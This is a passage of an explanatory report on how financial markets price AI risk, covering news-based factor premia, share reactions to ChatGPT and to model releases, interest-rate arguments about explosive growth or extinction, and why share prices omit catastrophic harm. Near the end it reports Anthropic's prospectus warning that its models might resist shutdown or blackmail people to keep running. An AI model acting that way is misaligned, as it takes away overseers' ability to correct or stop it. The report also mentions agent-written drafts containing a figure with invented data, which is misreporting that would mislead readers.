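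A factor's value on a given day is the amount of that day's coverage that belongs to its domain. If half of an article is about a topic, and 36% of that topic belongs to misinformation, the article adds 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.18, to the misinformation factor. The surprise is the difference between the factor's value that day and a forecast based on the previous day's value.

Shen estimated each share's sensitivity from three months of daily returns, then tracked its return over the following month. The tracked returns run from April 2017 to December 2025. The table shows how much more the most sensitive fifth of shares earned than the least sensitive fifth, after adjusting for six common influences on returns.

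| Factor | Number of topics behind it | Monthly alpha | t-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy and security | 4 | −0.33% | −0.87 |
| Misinformation | 1 | 0.57% | 2.23 |
| Malicious use | 5 | 0.44% | 1.65 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 10 | −0.10% | −0.31 |

With other adjustments, the misinformation alpha was as low as 0.49% a month and its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was as low as 1.81, below the value of about 2 needed to pass the usual 5% test. An alpha of 0.49–0.57% a month adds up to 6–7% a year, more than twice the extra return on tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares.

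A second method gave stronger results. Each month, Shen estimated how the next month's returns varied with sensitivity across about 3,700 shares, then averaged these estimates over time. The misinformation premium was positive and significant in all 30 versions of this test, but none of the 90 estimates for the other three factors was significant.

### Why "misinformation" might mean clearer rules

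The positive alpha is odd if the misinformation factor measures bad news, because shares that rise on bad news should earn lower returns. Shen therefore looked at the articles behind the factor's peaks. Many were about governments and companies responding to AI, including the EU AI Act, the White House executive order on AI and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments.

Shen argues that companies learn from a surge in this news which rules they will face. On this view, shares that gain from clear rules do worse when policy is uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them. The companies most sensitive to the factor also tended to have fast-growing assets, which fits Shen's argument because a company that is investing heavily has much to gain from knowing the rules in advance. If Shen is right, investors may welcome a voluntary safety pledge because it makes regulation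 more predictable, whether or not it makes any model safer.

There is little evidence for this reading. The factor is based on one topic, whose leading words include "trump", "president", "tiktok" and "election". Only 11 of the topic's 20 most typical articles discussed harm from AI, so the factor may partly track American politics in general. If the factor measured clarity about policy, one might expect it to fall when policy uncertainty rises, but its surprises had a correlation of only −0.045 with changes in a well-known newspaper index of economic policy uncertainty. This is weak evidence against the reading, because AI is a small part of what the index covers.

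The premium also appears in data that stop at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so neither the later boom in AI news nor the 2023 executive order can explain the premium before then. European work on AI ethics and rules on deepfakes had produced some earlier peaks in coverage of AI risk, though there were far fewer articles then.

### What the labels hide

The software assigned 36% of the election topic to misinformation, 34% to socioeconomic and environmental harm and 30% to malicious use. No other topic contributed to the misinformation factor, so that factor equals the election topic multiplied by 0.36. This scaling does not change which shares are most sensitive to the factor or what they earn. The same premium would have appeared under malicious use if the software had assigned the whole topic to that factor and the factor had contained nothing else.

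Labelling matters most for AI safety, because the safety domain received no weight from any topic. Shen therefore never tested whether investors demand a premium for the risk that AI systems fail or escape control. The newspaper did cover such risks. One headline that Shen gives as a clear case of AI risk was about a pioneer of the field who feared human extinction.

Some of this coverage probably counted towards other factors. The topic with the most articles about harm from AI (18 out of 20) had "human", "model" and "chatgpt" among its leading words. The software assigned 71% of that topic to malicious use and 29% to privacy and security. An article about a model misbehaving on its own could easily have been grouped under that topic.

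Shen expected safety risk to be hard to detect because most failures so far have involved particular systems and users. The sample contains no accident that shut down much of the economy.

### How far to trust the premium

Testing four factors makes a false positive more likely. If none were priced and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A simple correction is to require a t-statistic of about 2.5 instead of 2. The misinformation alpha in the table fails this stricter test. The estimates from the second method pass when Shen measures sensitivity over three or six months, but fail when the window is a year.

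Shen also tested all four factors together, which deals with this problem more directly. In nine of the ten versions with three-month windows, the joint test rejected the hypothesis that none of the factors was priced. It can't correct for other choices, such as the list of risk words or the number of topics. The 30 versions are also weaker evidence than 30 independent tests would be, because they use much the same shares and months.

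The alphas for misinformation and malicious use differ by only 0.14 percentage points, and each has a standard error of about 0.26, so the contrast between the two is weaker than the labels "priced" and "unpriced" suggest. The second method separates them better, though.

A bigger problem is that the sensitivities hardly last. The most and least sensitive fifths of stocks differed in sensitivity by 0.0916 when Shen formed the portfolios, but by 0.0044 in the month of the returns. Investors who held the portfolios had less than 5% of the exposure that supposedly earned them a premium.

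One reason may be that Shen matched each day's news with the next trading day's return, to avoid using articles that had not yet appeared. If investors react within hours, most of the reaction falls on the earlier day and the estimated sensitivity does not capture it.

These figures are therefore weak evidence about any one developer's cost of capital. If investors permanently required a return 6 percentage points higher, the price of the $25 share in the earlier examples would fall to $10. But if a company were in the most sensitive fifth for only a month, its share price would fall far less.

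### Social-responsibility scores and the launch of ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made many investors think harder about the profits and dangers of AI. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, grouped American companies by the rating firm MSCI's scores for environmental, social and governance conduct, leaving out technology companies to focus on businesses that use AI. From the day before the launch to ten trading days after it, abnormal returns averaged −2.9% for the lowest-scoring fifth and 1.0% for the highest.

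Most of the gap came from the worst scorers. After adjusting for size, industry and other characteristics, their returns were 2.3 percentage points lower than the middle fifth's, while the higher groups barely differed. Low scorers did worst when their staff and data made them especially exposed to AI. Of the three parts of the score, only the social part was clearly linked to returns, and data privacy had one of the strongest links.

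Ceccarelli and Wang think AI makes rare disasters, such as a large data breach, more likely at badly run companies. They attribute the fall in low scorers' shares to a higher risk premium rather than to lower expected payouts. Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts more for low scorers than for high scorers, but options that pay out after a crash in the share price became relatively more expensive for low scorers.

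Lower expected payouts could explain the whole fall, despite both findings. If investors decide that a company has a 3% chance of a scandal that would wipe out its value, its expected payouts fall by 3%. An analyst who forecasts the most likely profit would still leave the forecast unchanged. Insurance against a crash would also become more expensive, simply because a crash was more likely.

The theory must also explain why investors would demand a premium for a risk they can diversify away, such as an accident at a single company. A premium would make sense if AI scandals tended to hit many companies at once, or if many investors held shares in only a few companies.

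To look for a continuing premium, Ceccarelli and Wang tracked a portfolio that bought the lowest scorers and shorted the highest among companies with high exposure to AI. It gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024, compared with about 16% for the same strategy among less exposed companies. The 55% gain is far too large to be a risk premium created by the launch. If the low scorers had won back everything they lost in the first two weeks, the portfolio would have gained a few percent, or perhaps 10% among the most exposed companies. Something else must have driven most of the gain. The sample was also small, at only 211 companies.

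Ceccarelli and Wang do not claim to have found a new priced risk. Their t-statistics were below 3, the threshold that Harvey, Liu and Zhu proposed because researchers have tested so many possible factors. Only about a third of Shen's 30 estimates from the second method reach that threshold.

Low scorers also did worse in the three days around Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. Investors learned little about what AI could do from that news, so this result is better evidence that worries about safety or oversight can affect the shares of companies that use AI. The dismissal may also have made investors doubt whether OpenAI's customers could rely on its products.

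Any loss from the launch fell on shareholders of the low-scoring companies, not on OpenAI, so it gave OpenAI no reason to be more careful.

### Bank shares and AI breakthroughs

Banks are useful for testing whether investors expect AI to disrupt the wider economy. They could save money by using AI, but would lose money if it put their borrowers out of work or out of business. *Good AI, bad for banks?*, a study by Kerbl, an economist at Austria's central bank, looked for a reaction in the shares of 75 American and 54 European banks.

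One of its two methods used the share price of the chip maker Nvidia as a daily measure of progress in AI. Kerbl adjusted for the wider market and for Bitcoin, because people also used Nvidia's chips to mine cryptocurrency. American bank shares showed no significant response. The estimated change for a 10% rise in Nvidia's shares had a narrow margin of error, from −0.09% to 0.05%. European bank shares gained about 0.2% for the same rise, and large banks gained more than small ones.

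The other method was an event study of surprising AI releases chosen by a small panel of experts. The American data end in December 2024, so they cover only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a preview of OpenAI's o1. Together, these releases had no significant effect on American banks. Small European banks lost value after all three and after a fourth, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025.

Both methods have weaknesses. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, so any market reaction to it is hard to separate from the reaction to the banking crisis. Nvidia's share price can also fall when AI improves. DeepSeek-R1 was an advance in AI, but it sent Nvidia's shares down sharply because it suggested that developers might need fewer chips.

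Kerbl concludes that investors have no clear view of how AI will affect banks. But investors may instead have expected the savings and the bad loans to cancel out.

### Buying AI shares as insurance against AI

Fear of AI might even raise the price of AI shares. Someone who expects AI to take their job may buy shares in the companies that would profit. Chen (2026) models this idea in *Hedging the Singularity*. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote their instructions, the preface and most of one appendix. He also chose the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors by hand.

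In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in what AI can produce, which happens with probability p each year. Total consumption rises by a fraction η, but the typical household's share of it shrinks to a fraction φ of what it was. The rest goes to the owners of private AI companies. The household cannot invest in those companies but can buy listed AI shares, whose dividends grow faster than the economy when a singularity happens. With probability ξ, the singularity kills everyone instead.

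Let A be what the household would pay today for next year's dividend, per dollar of this year's dividend. If the ratio of price to dividend, v, stays constant, a share is worth next year's dividend plus next year's price, so v = A(v + 1). This gives

v = A / (1 − A)

where

A = δ(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × M × Γ]

Here δ measures the household's patience, γ is its aversion to risk and g is normal growth. Γ is how many times larger the share's dividends become in a singularity. M is how many times more valuable an extra dollar becomes to the household afterwards, and equals [φ(1 + η)]^(−γ).

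The baseline sets δ at 0.96, g at 2%, γ at 4 and both φ and η at 0.5. In a singularity, the household gets half its old share of an economy 1.5 times as large, so its consumption falls by 25%. An extra dollar is then worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much to the household. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level, compared with 1.2 times for other companies.

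In Chen's model, all shares would trade at about 9.5 times their dividends if there were no chance of a singularity. Chen's exact solutions show how that ratio changes as the probability rises.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares' price-dividend ratio | Other shares' price-dividend ratio | AI ratio divided by other ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
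| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

In the model, if the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, AI shares are twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends. Nearly all of this gap comes from the household's fear of losing income. If the household could insure itself fully, a singularity would make it richer, and the printed formula puts AI shares only about 4% above the others on the same measure.

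Extinction weakens the effect because insurance is worthless to someone who won't be alive to collect it. If every singularity caused extinction, the formula would give all shares the same ratio of about 8.6, slightly lower than if there were no risk.

The printed formula is only an approximation for AI shares. At a 1% chance it gives a ratio of about 76, while the exact ratio is 26.5. The formula treats each later singularity as more than tripling AI dividends again, which can't happen because AI companies already receive 32% of all dividends after the first one. The paper warns that the approximation gets worse when AI's share jumps a lot.

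Chen also writes in the preface that the agents missed relevant research and mishandled consumption after extinction, and that a proposition about when households would block AI development is wrong as written because of a flaw in the instructions. According to an appendix, early drafts contained a figure with invented data, which the agents later replaced. None of these problems affects the exact ratios, which follow from the stated assumptions.

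Those assumptions may still be wrong. The people whose jobs are most at risk often own few shares, so their fears may have little effect on prices. Listed companies might also lose out to private ones, or a government might tax away their gains. In the model, compensating displaced households lowers AI share prices because households then need less insurance. The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic should have a similar effect because they let the public buy shares that were previously out of reach, although investors still cannot buy shares in AI companies that have yet to be founded.

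If Chen's model is right, fear of AI lowers the cost of capital for AI developers. In the baseline with a 1% chance of a singularity and no extinction, the expected return works out at about 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on others. Developers could use the cheaper capital to build faster, which might make a singularity more likely, but the model holds that probability fixed.

The paper offers little evidence that investors behave this way. It notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but hopes of higher profits could also explain that. Shen's method allows a better test. If investors buy AI shares as insurance, shares that rise on news of lost jobs should earn less afterwards. The socioeconomic factor comes closest to measuring such news. Its alpha was slightly negative, as the theory predicts, but statistically indistinguishable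 from zero. The factor also mixes job news with news about data centres' use of electricity and water, so one based only on job news would be more informative.

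## What prices can say about extinction or explosive growth

Shen's method could not show whether investors worry about losing control of AI, and nobody could measure an extinction's effect on share prices afterwards. Interest rates are another way to find out what investors expect. In a January 2023 online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to make the world enormously richer within a few decades, or to kill everyone, long-term interest rates would be far higher than they were. They developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

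### Why either future should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, because they would rather spend the money while they are poorer. People who expect everyone to die have no reason to save. Either expectation should raise the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation), because borrowers must offer more to attract savings.

A standard approximation is

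r ≈ ρ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ² + h

Here r is the yearly real interest rate on a safe loan, and ρ (rho) measures people's impatience. γ measures how quickly people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, and σ is the standard deviation of that growth. The last term, h, is the yearly chance of extinction. Chow and colleagues count h as part of ρ and write the uncertainty term slightly differently, but their reasoning is the same.

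The formula describes a saver who is undecided between spending a dollar today and lending it for a year. If people will be 2% richer next year and γ is 2, an extra dollar will be worth about 4% less to them, so they want about 4% more dollars in return. If there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, they want another 1%. People who are unsure about the future save more and accept a lower rate, because an extra dollar is worth most in a bad year.

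Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 2, and growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2% (all figures are invented). The interest rate is then 1% + 4% − 0.12%, or 4.88%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 5.88%. An extra half a percentage point of growth would have the same effect, so an observer can't tell from the interest rate alone whether investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

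Explosive growth, which Chow and colleagues define as growth of at least 30% a year, would have a much larger effect. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no uncertainty, going from 2% growth to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. In their data, real rates had never exceeded 5%.

### What Chow and colleagues inferred from low rates

The real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds ended 2022 at 1.6%, after being below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021 the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%.

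Chow and colleagues compared these rates with what a simple model predicts for people who take AI forecasts seriously. They used estimates by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, which put the yearly chance of transformative AI at 2% until 2030, rising to 4% by the late 2030s. In the model, transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. The predicted 30-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would have added 6.5 percentage points, and the same chance within five years would have added 13.

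Raising the probability that AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% moved the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After ten years of 30% growth, people would consume nearly 14 times as much, and with γ at 1 an extra dollar would be worth only about a fourteenth as much to them. Savers today therefore have almost as little reason to put money aside for that future as for one without people. Long-term interest rates could show that investors expect either explosive growth or extinction without showing which one they expect.

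The link between growth and interest rates has some support in data. Chow and colleagues used professional forecasts from up to 89 countries and found that when expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. They also dropped cases in which expected growth had changed by more than half a point between surveys, so applying the result to a jump of 28 points is a very large extrapolation.

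The only evidence on extinction is indirect and comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi let people live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either considered transformative AI unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or were badly wrong. They leaned towards the first explanation, because prices often reflect information that few people have. After American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, for example, the economist Armen Alchian worked out from a 461% rise in lithium producers' shares that the bombs contained lithium. But some people already knew what was in the bombs, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI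 will arrive.

Interest rates did not rise as the theory would suggest, even after AI developers began predicting rapid progress. In March 2026, Basil Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

### Why rates might stay low anyway

Anyone who thinks interest rates are too low can bet on a rise by selling long-term bonds short. Chow and colleagues estimated that a 3-percentage-point rise would cut the value of a fund holding long inflation-linked bonds by 60%. Their estimate uses a rule that works well only for small changes, and the loss on a single payment due in 20 years would be closer to 45%. That would still give a short seller an excellent return. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about making such a bet.

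An investor who bets that interest rates will rise has to survive any losses until the bet pays off. If rates first fall by one point, a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years gains about 22%, and an investor betting against it loses that much. Few fund managers could tell their clients to wait ten more years. Investors who correctly predict the 2030s may therefore have little influence on prices in the 2020s.

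A bet on extinction has a worse problem, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. It can pay only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to trade. Chow and colleagues reply that someone could rule this out only by expecting both a very sudden catastrophe and very inattentive markets. They also point out that people who expect to die can borrow now. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5.

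But borrowing helps only people who badly want to spend the money on something, and lenders limit how much anyone can borrow. Borrowers who turn out to be wrong also have to repay the debt. And some people may plan only for the futures in which they survive, since their savings make no difference in the others. h would appear in interest rates only if many people believed in it and ran down their savings as a result.

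Uncertainty could also hide expectations of faster growth. In the earlier example, suppose investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 3% but become much less sure of it, so that σ rises from 2% to 10%. The higher forecast adds two points to the real rate and the extra uncertainty subtracts nearly three, so the rate falls from 4.88% to 4%. The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors also lowers rates, because people save to prepare for it. A worrying AI accident could therefore lower interest rates even though a threat of extinction should raise them.

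Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point and allow two exceptions to their argument, neither of which applies to extinction. First, if AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add years of healthy life, an extra dollar may remain valuable however rich they become, and they will keep saving. Second, the same is true if people mainly care about being richer than their neighbours, because growth that makes everyone richer doesn't change their relative position.

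The gains may also go to a few people. Chow and colleagues thought this would matter little, because investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth, and because an economy can't grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people. The first argument holds only if the people who get rich also set the price of safe bonds. The second is doubtful if machines do most of the work and many households have only their own savings to live on.

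### Saving to secure a share of AI wealth

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, models what happens if people save to get a larger share of the wages AI will earn. In the model, AI takes over all work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when this happens. In the baseline, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI labour.

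Every household therefore tries to build up capital beforehand. But if they all save an extra tenth, nobody's share grows, and they have all given up consumption for nothing. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

Despite all this saving, one-year interest rates in the model rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Unlike a bond, capital gives its owner a claim on future AI labour, so people will lend money only if the interest makes up for giving up that claim. At the same time, the return from using capital in production falls because there is so much more of it.

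This result depends heavily on bonds not counting towards a household's share of AI labour. If governments or markets divided up the labour according to total wealth, including bonds, lenders would lose nothing by holding bonds and would not need the extra interest. All households in the model also share the same forecasts, based on Cotra's estimates and those of the forecasting site Metaculus. Maresca acknowledges that most households probably don't think about AI this way.

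A year later, Maresca published another model with nearly the opposite result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares grows from 6% to over 20%. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds may gain little or even lose their wages, so they want to save more. Low interest rates are therefore compatible with very fast growth, and the inference Chow and colleagues drew in 2023 no longer follows.

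### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates respond to inflation, government borrowing and much else, so it is hard to learn about AI from their level alone. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines how US government bond yields changed around releases of new AI models. (A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises.) The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

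Long-term yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after a release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because outside testers had already seen some of the models. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this was chance by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates and counting how often these produced changes as extreme as the real ones. Chance would produce such changes about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, after a correction for testing many bonds. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%. A second test, which shifts the bond data forwards and backwards in time, gave 8% and 15% for the same two windows. This is fairly weak evidence on its own.

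The evidence is stronger when the releases are grouped by how Metaculus forecasts of the arrival date of the first general AI system changed around them. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, with corrected probabilities of 0.7% and 4% in the random-date test. Yields around the other 13 did not change by more than chance would explain. This grouping separates good and bad news about the speed of progress, which may be very different from good and bad news about safety.

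The pattern did not depend on any one release, but it lost statistical significance when Andrews and Farboodi left out certain pairs or trios. More than half of the releases were in 2025, when the windows overlapped a good deal, so the 30 releases provide less information than 30 separate events would.

### How much investors would have had to change their minds

In the formula for r, the yield falls if investors expect slower growth, a lower chance of extinction or more uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no sign that uncertainty changed. With γ at 2, the average release corresponds to a fall of either 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme event, meaning extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Either change would lower the interest rate by 0.098 points.

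These effects become implausible when added up. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, most of the normal growth rate in rich countries. Investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so they must have initially put it at 2.93% or higher. That amounts to a chance of at least nearly 60% over 30 years, which hardly any investor believed in 2022. The totals make sense only if investors changed their minds in the other direction between releases, or if yields fell for some other reason.

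The extinction explanation also fails a test that compares two kinds of government bond. If the chance of extinction before a given date rises, an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond maturing on that date lose the same proportion of their value, so the ratio of their prices stays the same. Around the releases, the ratio changed for long maturities, though the change was only marginally significant. Changes in the perceived chance of extinction therefore can't account for all of the movement.

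The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell. Its estimates added up to about the same drop in the chance of extreme events, roughly 3 percentage points, but over fewer releases, so the estimated effect of each release has shrunk as the sample has grown.

The interpretation has changed most. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", because falling yields are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. The 2026 version concludes that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to it. The newer conclusion is more cautious about what investors expect, and that caution is probably justified.

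### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several explanations, including Maresca's second model, are consistent with investors expecting faster growth. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI mostly enriches wealthy people, who save much of what they gain and so push up the price of safe assets. The hedging in Chen's model could have a similar effect if people who fear losing income to AI buy bonds as well as AI shares.

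Howard Kung and co-authors propose that faster growth would help the US government pay its debts, which makes its bonds safer. In that case the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that cost. Better prospects for AI might also lead companies to borrow more for data centres, which would push rates up, but something else must have outweighed any such effect.

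None of these accounts explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. One possibility is that the bad news wasn't very bad. Metaculus forecasters also estimate the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The average probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the releases that brought good news, and by 0.5 points around the others. But it was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all of these increases come from the earliest releases.

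Share prices might help to choose between the explanations, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around random dates. Even under the slower-growth explanation, the $25 share in the earlier examples would gain only about 1% if investors required a return 0.098 percentage points lower and expected growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower.

Nearly all the models in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study were closed, meaning that only their developers had copies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, which is harder to fit to any simple explanation. For all releases together, the effect was close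 to zero.

Yields moved in opposite directions after closed and open releases, which suggests that investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it is advancing. If they cared mainly about speed, both kinds of release should have moved yields in the same direction. Closed models may concentrate the gains in a few companies, while open models may spread them and lead many more companies to borrow for their own computers. Björkegren also suggests, only as one possible reading, that investors think closed releases make extreme outcomes less likely and open releases make them more likely.

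The two studies also disagree about good and bad news. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away. In the 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi, this difference is the strongest result. When Andrews and Farboodi added models from Meta and DeepSeek, which were mostly open, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less significant. These patterns come from a few dozen releases in three years, so some are likely to disappear as more models come out.

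### Extinction in a share price

A threat of extinction affects shares in much the same way as bonds. If everyone has a yearly chance h of dying, shareholders will receive next year's payout with probability 1 − h, the one after that with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Adding up the payouts gives approximately

P = D / (k − g + h)

D is still next year's payout, but g is now the growth of the company's payouts if people survive. The required return k leaves out h, so it is the return investors would want if extinction were impossible.

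Suppose D is $1, k − g is 4% and there is no risk of extinction. The share costs $25. The developer enters a race that adds 0.5 percentage points to its growth and 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of extinction (again, invented figures). The price rises about 5%, to 1/(0.04 − 0.005 + 0.003), or $26.32, even though the chance that everyone dies within 30 years has gone from zero to nearly 9%.

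The price rises because it reflects lost dividends but not the loss of life. With about 8 billion people in the world, a 0.3% chance of extinction in the first year means 24 million expected deaths. The formula treats this the same as a 0.3% chance that the company closes without anyone dying. An extra percentage point of annual growth offsets a percentage point of annual extinction risk, even though a 1% annual risk adds up to about a 50% chance of extinction within 70 years.

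Suppose an investor has $100,000 of the developer's shares and would need at least $10,000 to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The race gains this investor about $5,300, but the risk of death it creates in the first year alone is as bad as losing $30,000, so the investor should vote against it. Trading the shares, however, doesn't change the risk of death for either the buyer or the seller, so neither has a reason to let the value of their own life affect the price.

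The example also assumes that k stays the same, which is reasonable if only one company grows faster. If AI speeds up the whole economy by half a point and γ is 2, the formula for r adds a point to the required return. The price then falls 17%, to 1/(0.04 + 0.01 − 0.005 + 0.003), or $20.83. Most of that fall would happen without extinction risk. If γ were 1, the faster growth would raise k and g equally, leaving only the small loss from h. This is one reason Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

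### A risk that all companies share

Extinction would end payouts from every company, whether it is a bakery or an AI developer. The table shows what happens to three companies if h rises from zero to 0.3% and nothing else changes.

| Required return minus growth (k − g) | Price per $1 of payout before | Price after | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $50.00 | $43.48 | 13.0% |
| 4% | $25.00 | $23.26 | 7.0% |
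| 8% | $12.50 | $12.05 | 3.6% |

Companies whose payouts lie furthest in the future lose the most. That group includes many AI developers, but also a fast-growing drug company that had nothing to do with the danger. A slow-growing company would lose less than either, even if it had caused all of the danger.

A rise in h lowers all share prices together, so the fall doesn't show which company was responsible. If news of a dangerous model raised h by 0.3 points, shares in both the developer and the average company might fall by 7%. If the developer's shares normally move one for one with the market, their abnormal return would then be zero, and its managers would see no sign that investors blamed them.

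Investors also can't avoid extinction risk by moving their money into bonds or a more careful developer, because extinction would wipe out every investment at once. Chow and colleagues note that the risk therefore can't help explain why shares earn more than bonds. It raises the return that every borrower and company has to promise, so a reckless developer is at no disadvantage to its rivals in raising money. Extinction would also leave no court to award damages, which makes it the extreme case of harm that a company can't pay for.

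Owners of the whole market have the strongest financial reason to object. Suppose the developer in the race is worth $1 trillion in a $50 trillion market, and all companies start with k − g at 4%. If only the developer grows faster, its value rises by about $53 billion, while the rise in h lowers the combined value of the other companies by $3.4 trillion. A fund that owns 7% of every company gains less than $4 billion on the developer and loses about $240 billion on the rest. Only a large rise in the other companies' payouts could offset that loss.

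The loss would be easier to act on if investors could see it in prices. A rise in h should both lower the whole stock market and raise real interest rates, but the same thing often happens when a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation.

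## When a developer's share price would reflect the harm it risks

Extinction is the extreme case of harm that a share price leaves out. Most of the damage an AI developer might do is smaller, and the share price does reflect some of it. For the price to reflect a harm, investors must be able to see the risk, and someone must be able to trace the harm to the company. The law or the company's customers must make it pay, and it must have the assets to do so. It must bear the cost within the period investors care about, and someone who knows about the risk must be able to trade on it.

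Suppose a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of doing $500 billion of harm to other people (all figures are invented). The expected harm is $5 billion a year. If a court would make the company pay one time in ten, a developer worth $1.5 trillion expects to pay $0.5 billion a year. If k − g in the share-price formula is 5%, that lowers its value by $10 billion, or about 0.7%. A developer worth $50 billion that runs the same risk expects to pay only $0.05 billion a year, because it can't pay more than the $50 billion it is worth.

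The smaller company's shares fall further in percentage terms, by 2%, but its owners bear a much smaller part of the harm. If H is the harm, A is what the company can pay and q is the chance that a court makes it pay, shareholders bear a fraction

q × min(H, A) / H

of the expected harm. That is 10% at the larger company and 1% at the smaller one.

This fraction determines which precautions are worth paying for to a company. Suppose better security would cost $0.2 billion a year and halve the risk, saving society $2.5 billion a year. The larger company would save $0.25 billion a year, enough to justify the cost, but the smaller one would save only $0.025 billion.

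### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages, KSAT reported. Anthropic told investors that its models might "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to keep themselves running, and that a flaw in one model could pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate". According to NDTV Profit's summary of the filing, Anthropic uses its judgement to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will spot every ability it should restrict.

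The warnings these outlets quote include no probability or likely cost, so an investor can't put them into a valuation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), has been more specific. According to The State of AI, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, or about 1% a year. In the previous section's example, where k − g is 4%, adding a 1% yearly chance of extinction would lower the share price from $25 to $20. Investors paid more than the original price range for Anthropic's shares, so few of them can have used his estimate.

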